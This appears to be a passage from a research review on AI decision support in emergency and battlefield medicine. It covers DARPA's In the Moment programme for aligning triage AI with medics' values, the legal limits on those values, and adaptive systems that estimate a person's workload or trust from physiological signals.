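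| Support | Decisions | Correct, if final answer came during the recording | Correct, if final answer came afterwards | Odds of a correct decision compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information | 204 | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 408 | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

Only information plus recommendations was significantly better than no support (p = 0.01). With information alone, the improvement was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.33). Neither kind of support significantly changed how much of the available time people took to reach a first answer (p = 0.87) or a final one (p = 0.34).

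Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. In the other 71, participants answered correctly 36 times, answered wrongly 34 times, and ran out of time once. They had chosen most of the wrong answers before the recommendation appeared, and only two people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing it. Across all decisions with recommendations, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). Advice that arrives before people have formed a view might influence them more.

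### Why the result is awkward

In this experiment, the version with recommendations produced a clear benefit, but the information display alone did not. People who favour informing would have expected the display to help by itself and recommendations to add a risk of overreliance.

However, the two kinds of support did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.44, 95% interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15). Even if they are equally good, one may show a significant improvement over no support while the other does not. The test of information alone was also weaker, with half as many decisions. The interval for information alone runs from odds about a fifth lower than with no AI to odds nearly twice as high, so the study does not show that information is useless or that recommendations are better.

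The timing of participants' answers also makes it hard to credit the recommendations with the whole improvement. Participants who settled on an answer during the recording, before any recommendation appeared, were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, though both displays had given the same information. Part of this gap arises because wrong answers that participants later corrected don't count as settled during the recording. But participants corrected only 16 wrong answers after a recommendation appeared, about 4% of the 408 decisions. The paper also reports 15 switches from right to wrong after correct recommendations, although its counts for that group fall three short of the total.

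Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation helps by making people reconsider. Some participants described this effect, including an emergency physician who valued even wrong advice because "it forces me to stop and think". Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. A surgeon found it "discomfiting" to disagree with the machine, and a trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting it when treating a real patient.

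A larger experiment also casts doubt on the idea that less direct advice protects judgement. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult written cases and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Some saw one recommended treatment, some two or three options to consider, and others options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. An expert panel had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

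The AI did poorly on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider, 42.9% for those shown options to avoid and 47.1% for those without AI. Physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with options to avoid (p = 0.002), but no format was significantly better than no AI. When the recommendation was bad, physicians often did well by choosing a similar plan, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. They also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and this increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good.

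So a direct recommendation doesn't necessarily stop experts from thinking, and a vaguer one isn't necessarily safer. But all three formats gave the machine's assessment of treatments, and none let physicians examine the evidence for their own idea, so the experiment didn't test Miller's proposal. It also had no time limit, and physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case.

### Judgement when there are only seconds

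Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for changes in judgement that accuracy scores miss. They asked 290 members of the public whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI support or none. To find out how much evidence people needed before saying yes, they calculated

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false themes that they accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people said yes on less evidence.

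Suppose a doctor transfuses 69% of the children who need blood and 31% of those who don't. The Z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so c is 0. Another doctor transfuses 84% of the children who need blood and 50% of those who don't. The Z values are about 1 and 0, so c is −0.5. If half the children need blood, the first doctor is right in 69% of cases and the second in 67%, but the second misses fewer children who need blood and gives many more unnecessary transfusions.

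Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 compared with no AI (p = 0.002), and by 0.34 when they came with explanations. The 0.09 drop with hypothesis-driven support was not significant (p = 0.137). Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven support preserves people's own standard of evidence. This is plausible but uncertain, because they report no test directly comparing that design with plain recommendations. A lower threshold can be an improvement if people were already too cautious, or if missing a case is much worse than a false alarm.

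Hypothesis-driven support was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for plain recommendations. We can't infer much from word puzzles about how long a trauma surgeon would need, but an extra 20 seconds would be a serious delay during a cardiac arrest.

In the trauma experiment, participants gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, but before the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. If clinicians behave this way in real emergencies, much of the information a partner displays will arrive after they have made up their minds. The display would then do little to improve their judgement, even though they keep the authority to decide.

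A person with a few seconds also has to rely on the machine's choice of what to show. Participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried less about the information display than about recommendations, and one expected the display to be "pretty objective". But it highlighted some findings and left out any that the team had not yet collected. A doctor who glances at it and sees nothing in red may conclude that the child is stable when nobody has checked the abdomen. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest displaying missing information too, which would help if the list were short enough to read.

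People can also leave a decision unmade. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, studied a tablet that gave guideline-based prompts during the treatment of 30 real trauma patients in Germany. An observer recorded 74 prompts that called for something the team had not done or that contradicted what it was doing. Teams acted on 37% of these prompts and neither carried out nor discussed 47%. The other 16% were inappropriate. The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in ten patients who may have needed it. Some doctors may have correctly rejected the prompt without saying so, but in other cases perhaps nobody considered it.

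Teams most often acted on prompts about routine steps, such as placing a second intravenous line or checking whether a patient's tetanus vaccination was up to date. Yet in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), critical care clinicians treating sepsis were more bothered by AI that intervened in standard decisions than by AI that helped with discretionary ones, such as how much fluid to give. Clinicians may resent reminders about the steps a busy team is most likely to forget.

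## The case for delegating whole decisions to the partner

Better information may not help clinicians who have already made up their minds, or who never get round to discussing a prompt. There may also be too few clinicians to make every decision. Suppose one medic must approve an evacuation decision for each of the 54 casualties in DARPA's tornado scenario. At 20 seconds each, the approvals take 18 minutes, during which she treats nobody. If she approves them faster, she is no longer properly checking each decision.

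People who favour delegation prefer to settle beforehand which decisions the machine makes alone and how a person can take them back. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), greater confidence in delegating could let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly, guided by the principles of an experienced medic. This depends on the machine deciding about as well as the responsible person would, which is much easier to establish for some decisions than for others.

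### A decision that machines already make

Emergency care already delegates one life-and-death decision, whether to shock a patient's heart, to the automated external defibrillator. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the heart's electrical rhythm. If it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood, or certain very fast rhythms, it prepares a shock. A semi-automatic model then prompts the bystander to press a button, while a fully automatic one gives a warning and delivers the shock itself. The bystander doesn't judge the rhythm with either model, and the button mainly lets them check that nobody is touching the patient.

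This decision is suitable for delegation for several reasons. The device measures the signal it needs directly, and cardiologists largely agree on which rhythms call for a shock, so manufacturers can test the software on recordings that experts have already classified. Most bystanders can't read a heart trace, and the patient could die waiting for an expert. If the device misses a shockable rhythm, it checks again a couple of minutes later. People also still make the surrounding decisions, such as whether to attach the pads.

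The facts relevant to choosing which casualty to evacuate first may come from a drone, a pulse sensor and a shouting relative. A casualty who misses the first vehicle may die before the second arrives. Experienced medics may disagree about the right choice even when they agree on the facts.

### Copying a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme (ITM) concerns such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult if trusted experts disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values complicate the choice. Without correct answers for comparison, researchers can't count a machine's errors on these decisions. DARPA took its approach from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers check whether a program's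 line falls within the range of theirs. ITM similarly compares a machine's decisions with those of trusted people.

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Turek, the programme's first manager, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the machine. He wanted to know whether people are more willing to delegate when the machine shares their values and attitude to risk, just as a senior doctor may be happier to leave a ward with a colleague who would make the same choices. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), he expected the research to lead to both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that people could override.

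The process begins with a medic answering a series of hard cases. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 of them for an early stage of the programme. In one, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn of a second patient, equally badly hurt, inside a shop. The ambulance has room for only one patient. The police say the man in the ambulance is an armed robber who shot the other patient, the shop's clerk.

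Hu and colleagues treat keeping the robber aboard as a sign of high "continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient rather than switch to a new one. The case also involves merit, or how much a medic favours patients who are not to blame for what happened. On scales from 0 to 1, one medic's answers to many such cases might give her 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for continuing care, while a second medic might get 0.2 and 0.8.

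The next step is to set a language model to a medic's profile. In Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the software company describes how its system for ITM does this. The language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, measure closeness as a straight-line distance. With two attributes, it is

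d = √[(m − M)² + (c − C)²]

where m and c are the option's scores for merit and continuing care, and M and C are the medic's. With invented scores for the two options, the results are:

| Option | Merit | Continuing care | Distance from first medic | Distance from second medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robber aboard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Unload him and take the clerk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

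The machine chooses the clerk when set to the first medic's profile and the robber when set to the second's. Because the language model only scores the options, a reviewer can see which scores led to the choice. The same scores work for any medic, so changing the profile doesn't require retraining the model.

Researchers then calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the machine's decisions match the medic's. One simple way would be to work out a profile from the machine's decisions and compare it with hers. If the machine's profile were 0.7 for merit and 0.4 for continuing care, its distance from the first medic's would be about 0.14. The greatest possible distance is about 1.41, so the machine would be 90% of the way from the worst possible match to a perfect one. Finally, the medic reads the decisions of several decision-makers, rates her trust in each, and says which she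 would delegate to.

### How well a model can take on a profile

Hu and colleagues used a simpler method than the distance calculation. They described an attribute to a language model and told it to act as someone high or low in that attribute. They also asked each question several times, and counted it against an option if the model chose it under the opposite instruction. With the best model, Llama 2 13B, the share of choices that matched a "high" target rose from 49.4% without instructions to 83.0%, and for a "low" target it rose from 50.6% to 86.4%. Another small model, Falcon 7B, barely improved overall. Both models are now several generations old.

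The cases are open to dispute. In one, a medic can either treat six patients with an inexperienced colleague, giving all six a moderate chance of survival, or treat three alone, giving them a high chance, and leave the colleague three with a low chance. Hu and colleagues call the second option risk-averse. If the chances are 50%, 90% and 10%, both options save three patients on average, and the number of survivors varies less under the second (a standard deviation of about 0.7 against 1.2). But a medic could just as reasonably think that leaving three people with a 10% chance is the bigger gamble, and she would then get the wrong score for risk aversion.

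Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found frequent labelling errors in the 62 cases, so they corrected the errors and expanded the set to 200. Even with the corrected cases, the models they tested followed some targets much better than others. With a majority vote over several answers, GPT-4o matched 89% of "high" targets but only 49.5% of "low" ones. Their own method, which first lists the relevant facts and filters out those that shouldn't count, raised the match on "low" targets to 68%. Hu and colleagues suggest that models lean towards the "high" end by default. If so, a model may reproduce a medic's decisions less accurately when her priorities differ from its defaults. Newer models may follow "low" targets better.

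### What medics preferred

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's evaluation with military medical staff. They recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from an Air National Guard unit in Virginia and an army division in Hawaii, and analysed results from 64. They measured four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus (favouring patients from one's own military unit), concern for personal safety, and whether a medic tends to search for more casualties or stay with current ones.

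Each participant then rated their trust in decision-makers that were aligned with their own profile, misaligned with it, or not set to any profile (the baseline). Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its alignment score was higher. The correlation was 0.22 when the machine matched one attribute (p = 0.002) and 0.23 when it matched several (p < 0.001), so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

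When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, however, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which is Kitware's stated target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The two results are compatible. If one medic rates the aligned machine 3 out of 5 and the baseline 2, and a more trusting medic rates them 5 and 4, both prefer the aligned machine, but the second medic trusts the baseline more than the first trusts the aligned machine. Such differences weaken the overall correlation without affecting the forced choice.

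The 85% is good evidence that medics can recognise, and prefer, a machine that decides more as they do. It is much weaker evidence that they would delegate to it, because even a medic who would rather keep every decision had to pick one of the two decision-makers. DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional as another decision-maker, whose identity participants would not know. McVay and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would have shown whether medics prefer the aligned machine to a competent colleague.

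Dstl ran a related trial with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. After that, participants reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with them. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

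Hiding the AI lets the researchers study shared priorities separately from people's feelings about machines. But a positive result would then show willingness to delegate to a like-minded medic, and participants might answer differently if they knew the medic was software.

### Agreement is not competence

A machine can apply a medic's values and still be bad at triage. If it misreads a faint pulse and classes a dying casualty as stable, it may send the vehicle elsewhere even though it applies her priorities correctly. She may also trust it more because its other choices resemble her own, so a high alignment score could make her trust less well calibrated.

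Defenders can reply that ITM is meant to supplement tests of competence. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", and a hospital or army could require a machine to pass medical tests before aligning it with anyone's values. This reply works well for choices like the one between the robber and the clerk, where the facts are known and only the priorities are disputed. In most emergencies, though, someone first has to find out who is bleeding, how badly, and how long they can wait, and the ITM evaluation gives little evidence about whether a machine can do that.

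Medics can also agree with a machine because both make the same mistake. If a medic habitually underestimates injuries in older people, she may trust a machine that copies her decisions because it repeats her error. Comparing the machine's decisions with the spread of experts' decisions, as DARPA first proposed, would offer some protection, because it would expose choices that no trusted medic would make.

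Someone also has to choose whose profile to use. In the example, the clerk's place in the ambulance depends on which of the two medics supplied the values. Decisions already vary with the medic on duty, and a written profile at least lets others examine those values before an emergency. But a machine could apply one medic's preferences to every casualty at a site, not only the patients that medic could reach.

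### Preferring a machine and relying on it

A medic risks nothing by choosing a decision-maker in a study, but during an attack she would be handing over decisions about people she knows, perhaps without being able to see the machine's data. Participants' attribute scores predicted some of their behaviour in a more open virtual-reality scenario, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This supports the researchers' measure of the medics' priorities, but it doesn't show that the medics would let a machine act on those priorities.

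Preferences expressed in calm conditions are still relevant if people delegate decisions in advance, because they will make that choice in a planning meeting or during training. But these preferences can't predict whether people will keep to the arrangement. A medic might take back control after the machine's first strange decision, or be so overwhelmed that she gives it far more authority than anyone planned.

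Research outside emergency care suggests that people usually delegate more to a system when they trust it more, but not always. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports that when participants' trust rose one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. It also considers mismatches, such as people who trust the system but keep oversight and people who delegate fully despite low trust. Participants who could inspect and edit a diagram behind the AI's answers tended to delegate more, but their delegation did not match their trust any better. The study measured stated intentions, so it can't show what a medic would do in an emergency.

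### Values that a medic may not apply

Two of the four attributes in the ITM evaluation conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise interprets the rule as allowing priority for medical reasons but not for nationality. A medic has no medical reason to treat a soldier first because he belongs to her unit, or to leave an attacker until last because he started the fight.

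Article 12 makes no exception for medical ties, which weakens one possible defence of these preferences, that they matter only when medical reasons run out. Dstl's example of affiliation focus does involve casualties with comparable injuries, one of whom has to be treated first, but a medic can choose by treating whoever is closer. McVay and colleagues don't limit merit or affiliation focus to ties in their definitions either.

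Researchers can also fairly say that measuring a preference doesn't mean endorsing it. An army may want to know whether its medics favour their own unit, if only to train them not to. But ITM also builds machines that act on the preferences it measures. A machine set to the profile of a medic who once broke the rule by favouring a friend under fire would break it every time the situation arose.

To keep an attribute such as merit out of the machine's decisions, designers would have to remove it from the distance calculation and make sure that blame didn't influence the model's scores for the remaining attributes. Setting the merit target to zero would not exclude it. In the ambulance example, a target of zero makes the machine favour the option with the lowest merit score, which is to keep the robber, the person to blame, aboard.

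The method that Chen, Wang and colleagues propose comes closer to this because it can discard facts such as a casualty's social identity before weighing the options. But when people reviewed its output, scoring and filtering were among the parts that most needed improvement. An army could test such a filter by giving the machine pairs of cases that differ only in the casualty's unit, or in whether the casualty was to blame for the attack, and checking whether its decision changes.

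Other attributes raise less of a legal problem. Choosing whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one can be a medical decision, since an undiscovered patient may be in greater danger. Dstl's trial also covered patients' life expectancy and potential quality of life. Both can be relevant to treatment, but a machine that copies a medic's view of which lives are worth living could disadvantage disabled casualties.

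## The case for a partner that senses and adapts to human state

A medic who decides in a planning meeting how much to delegate to a machine has to guess how busy she will be. If she keeps too many decisions, she may have no time for them when forty casualties arrive at once. If she delegates too many, she may spend a quiet shift watching a screen and react slowly when she has to step in. People who favour an adaptive partner conclude that no fixed division of work suits both situations, so they want the partner to estimate her workload, stress or trust and adjust what it does.

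Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, start from evidence that people perform worse when they have too much or too little to do. They argue that the partner needs to know what kind of load a person is under, as well as how much. Suppose a nurse is calling out drug doses while an alarm sounds. If the partner takes over one of her other tasks, she still has to talk over the alarm, but replacing the sound with a light would solve the problem.

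A partner that doesn't adapt can also create work. In *Control Without Control* (2026), people using an assistive robot that didn't adapt described compensating for its fixed actions. Everyone who commented on coordination effort (seven people in one study and four in another) said that robots that adapted to them reduced it. But this worked only when the robots adapted as people expected.

### From a signal to a change and back

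*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* groups the triggers for adaptation by whether they come from the situation, the person's behaviour or the person's body. A partner that shortens its messages whenever more than ten casualties arrive treats every medic alike, whereas one that responds to slow replies or a racing heart can treat two medics differently in the same situation.

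Heard and colleagues built a system that shows the later steps. Volunteers walked between separate computer screens to do four jobs: following a target with a joystick, resetting warning lights and gauges, keeping fuel tanks at the right level and answering radio requests. Sensors recorded their heart rate and its variability, breathing, posture, the noise around them, and the speed, loudness and pitch of their speech. Every five seconds, a separate neural network for each kind of load estimated that load from the last 30 seconds of data. The system added the estimates and classed the total as too low, normal or too high. Another network used the last three sets of estimates to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the person would perform a minute later.

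The software took over the tasks that the person wasn't working on if predicted performance fell below 0.70, or if three estimates in a row showed overload. It handed tasks back when the prediction rose above 0.85, or after three estimates of underload. The gap between the two thresholds and the wait for three estimates keep small fluctuations from switching a task back and forth. The software also delayed sound alerts by five seconds if the person was talking or already had too much to listen to. If the delay didn't help, it used only a visual signal.

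Knowing when to withdraw help is difficult because successful help removes the signs of strain. The rule may withdraw it while the work that caused the strain is still there. Heard and colleagues warn that frequent switching can itself raise workload, since people have to keep checking which tasks are theirs. For example, a nurse placing a drip may not notice that the system has handed the medication timer back to her.

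A partner can also adapt in smaller ways than taking over a task. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), which concerns factory assembly, proposes matching the adaptation to the type of difficulty a camera detects. If a worker hesitates more and more when the robot passes a part, the robot could slow the handover. If the worker's attention keeps shifting, simpler instructions might help more.

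### Two attempts to infer trust from the body

A partner could also adapt to how much a person trusts it, for instance by showing its evidence when the person ignores a reliable warning. To do that, it would need to track the person's trust from moment to moment.

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, asked 12 people to supervise a simulated system that reported whether satellite data showed troops moving. Each person used a different version of the system on each of four days. The versions were correct 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants rated their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings.

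Six sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, sweating, eye movements, the brain's electrical activity and the oxygen in its blood. The software also logged behaviour, such as how often participants checked the system's reports or disagreed with them. Together with questionnaires about personality and background, this gave 680 candidate predictors for a linear model:

estimated trust = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ

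Each X is a predictor and each β is its weight. A statistical method that discards the least useful predictors kept about 320 on average. The model's average Q² was 0.64 on trials not used to fit it, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This test was fairly easy because, for each trial held back, the model's training data included the other five trials from the same session, completed by the same person with the same system. The model did worse on people who were not in its training data. The candidate predictors also included participants' ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendation, which comes close to asking them about trust. Rindfuss and colleagues accept that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors at work. They have not yet determined how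 few would be enough, so the brain recordings may add little to the click data.

Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, built models that infer trust from brain activity alone. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a space-station rack with either 90% or 30% accuracy. The students moved a slider whenever their trust changed, while 62 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

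The researchers suspected that trust depends on how brain regions work together, more than on how active each region is. For each pair of electrodes, they measured how steady the timing between the two signals was over 0.4 seconds:

ψ = (1/N) |Σ e^(iΔφ)|

Here Δφ is the difference between the two waves' positions in their cycles, taken at N moments. If one wave always runs 10 degrees ahead of the other, ψ is 1. If the difference goes from 0 to 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the four terms cancel out and ψ is 0. Pairs that scored above 0.89 counted as linked, and the links formed a network that changed from moment to moment. The researchers calculated five measures of the network's shape, such as the share of possible links present, at each of 34 frequencies, which gave 170 candidate predictors. They fitted a separate linear model to each student's data, using 30 predictors, and compared it with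 a model that used signal strength in each region.

For all ten students, the network across the front and centre of the head predicted trust with smaller errors than signal strength did. The errors were a few per cent smaller for some students and more than half smaller for one. But Bales and colleagues did not test any model on a new person. They also chose their test points at random from the same session, so a test point could fall very close in time to points the model had learned from. A medic using this method would have to wear the cap and rate her trust in a partner many times before the partner could estimate it.

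Both studies had the most difficulty with people whose trust swung widely. This is a serious weakness because a partner has the most reason to respond when trust changes suddenly.

Models that estimate a person's mental state can sometimes work on people they weren't trained on. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier model that detected suspicion in such people with 76% accuracy from blood oxygen in the brain. Workload estimates also vary in quality. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in which brain, heart and skin measures explained only 2.2% of the variation in how hard the pilots felt they were working. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, an estimator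 that works in real time and holds up across individuals, tasks and types of team. A microphone is also much easier to wear than a cap of electrodes. But the estimator measures only the load from speaking, so it could miss an overwhelmed nurse who has gone quiet.

### Experiments in which the partner adapted

Even a good estimate is useful only if acting on it helps. Heard and colleagues tested their system with 18 people. Ten worked without adaptation, and the other eight each tried two of three versions: one that took over tasks, one that changed how it communicated, and one that did both. During the overloaded periods, the averages were:

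| Adaptation | Overall performance (0–1) | Time fuel tanks were in range | Warnings dealt with | Seconds to answer the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 68% | 60% | 9.8 |
| Takes over tasks | 0.77 | 93% | 85% | 5.1 |
| Changes communication | 0.72 | 99% | 76% | 4.4 |
| Both | 0.66 | 61% | 75% | 3.5 |

People also rated their workload during these periods lower with adaptation (15.2 against 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30, p < 0.01), though their NASA-TLX scores after the whole session were almost the same. The overall scores are hard to compare when the software took over tasks, because they cover only the tasks a person still had, so the fairest comparison is between no adaptation and changed communication. People managed the fuel worse when the software both took over tasks and changed its communication than when it didn't adapt, so adding more kinds of help isn't always better.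 With groups this small, some of the differences may reflect who was in them.

The radio times make the system look better than it was. When it detected overload, it let people change the radio frequency by speaking instead of walking to the screen. But the software only detected that they were talking and assumed they had named the right frequency. People might also have done just as well with a speech option that was always on, which would need no estimate of workload.

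In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues tested adaptation in teams of two people and two robots on a virtual space station. The robots repaired damaged power tubes, but a person had to switch each tube off first and on again afterwards. Meanwhile, the people had to mark rock formations on a map from coordinates they heard.

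The system estimated workload from the size of the pupil, which widens slightly with mental effort but changes much more with light. To separate the two, the researchers showed each person a screen that brightened from black to white in 18 steps, and fitted a curve to the pupil's response. During the task, the software subtracted the size that the light alone would produce, then smoothed the remainder, squared it and smoothed it again. From a practice session that became steadily harder, it calculated a personal threshold:

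τ = mean + 2 × standard deviation

Every 30 seconds, the software checked whether either person's highest signal value had passed the threshold τ. If it had, the robots spent at least the next 30 seconds in a supportive mode. Normally they patrolled and announced only which wing had a damaged tube. In supportive mode, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded people to come. While it waited, it could not find damage elsewhere.

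Teams repaired an average of 8.5 tubes in ten minutes with adaptive robots and 4.5 with the other robots (p = 0.003), and fewer tubes broke permanently. Their map work did not change significantly. These results come from 13 of the 24 pairs, because the researchers lost eight to technical problems and excluded three whose estimates never rose high enough to trigger adaptation.

Nearly twice as many repairs is a large gain, but it may have little to do with sensing workload. The adaptive robots were in supportive mode about 80% of the time, perhaps because one brief peak was enough to trigger it. They gave more useful information in that mode, so robots that always named the broken tube might have done as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that permanently supportive robots would do worse because they would miss new damage, but they did not test this.

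A better comparison would use robots that switch modes equally often but at random times. If they helped less than adaptive robots, the timing must matter. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* cites this kind of evidence from medicine, where a trial in Parkinson's disease found that brain stimulation adjusted to the patient's signals can outperform constant stimulation.

*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested a surgical robot with an extra arm that sucked away blood when the user's brain activity and gaze suggested high workload, which the software could detect with about 80% accuracy. Ten people practised stitching on a bleeding simulator. They finished in 334 seconds on average with the automatic arm, compared with 486 when they controlled the suction themselves. Their self-reported workload (NASA-TLX)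 fell from 35 to 23, but the system's own measure of workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.14). This is good evidence for automatic suction, but it doesn't show that the arm needed to sense workload, because an arm that started whenever its camera saw blood might have saved as much time.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of timing. People supervised a robot exploring an area while they also sorted objects. When the robot used a learned policy to decide when to ask for help, it covered more ground than with a fixed threshold or with no alerts, and it interrupted people less than with the threshold. The policy based its decisions on how well the robot was performing and how much a person's help would achieve. So a partner may be able to time its requests well without physiological sensing.

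There is less evidence from disaster response. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a search-and-rescue scenario in which a system adjusted the division of authority between a person and robots according to the person's attention. Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, present a design, which the paper does not test, for a firefighting robot that would move between remote control and full delegation, partly according to the operator's trust. Relying on trust alone would be dangerous, since an operator who trusts a poor robot too much would give it more authority. Under the plan, the robot would therefore also estimate its own reliability and reduce its autonomy when it meets something it can't handle.

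### When an uncertain estimate justifies a change

Suppose an autonomous partner checks a medic's state once a minute and adapts whenever it detects overload, and she is overloaded at 6 of the 60 checks in an hour. With 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, its detector would on average correctly flag 5.1 of those 6 checks and wrongly flag 8.1 of the other 54. Only 5.1 of the partner's 13.2 adaptations, or 39%, would come when she is overloaded.

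If the medic were overloaded at half the checks, the share of changes that were needed would rise to 85% with the same detector. A partner could therefore improve its guesses by accounting for how many casualties are waiting.

Whether 39% is good enough depends on what the partner does. Let p be the probability that the person is overloaded, B the benefit of a needed change and C the cost of an unneeded one. Compared with doing nothing, adapting brings an expected gain of

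pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the partner should adapt if

p > C / (B + C)

Holding back a routine message might do 10 units of good when the medic is overloaded and 1 unit of harm when she isn't. The change is worth making if the chance that she is overloaded is above 1/11, or 9%, so an alarm that is right 39% of the time easily justifies it. Taking over a casualty's triage might do the same good when she is overloaded, but 20 units of harm if she was coping and had just noticed something the machine missed. The threshold rises to 20/30, or 67%, so the partner should leave triage to the medic if it has only that alarm to go on.

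The partner could also wait for more evidence. If the detector's errors were independent, a second alarm in a row would raise the probability of overload from 39% to 78%, and a third to 95%. But even if the overload lasted through all three checks, the chance of three alarms would be only 61%, and the medic would have waited two more minutes for help. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. In the system that Heard and colleagues built, successive estimates shared 25 of their 30 seconds of data, so one burst of chest compressions could distort several in a row.

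*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends a similar scale of responses. Weak evidence might justify continued monitoring or a question to the pilot, and moderate evidence might justify a simpler display. Only strong evidence combined with severe consequences would justify recommending that a task be transferred or taking a preauthorised safety action.

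The rule assumes that B is known, but Vogl (2026) argues in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that detecting a person's state doesn't show that harm will follow or that a change would prevent it. In *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training*, some trainees flew accurately under high measured workload, while others strayed further from their targets under moderate workload. Similarly, an intervention may not help a nurse who is performing well under high workload, even if the sensor has read her state correctly. Vogl wants systems to treat not intervening as a valid option. He also cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, with benefits that depended on the task.

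The harm from a change can also be hard to see when the change happens. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* compared people whose automation did more of a conflict-detection task with people whose automation did less. When the automation missed a conflict, those with more help took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it, and their workload was not significantly lower. Unneeded changes may also do more harm as they add up, since a medic who ignores the first one might switch the system off after the eighth.

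### Agreeing on changes beforehand

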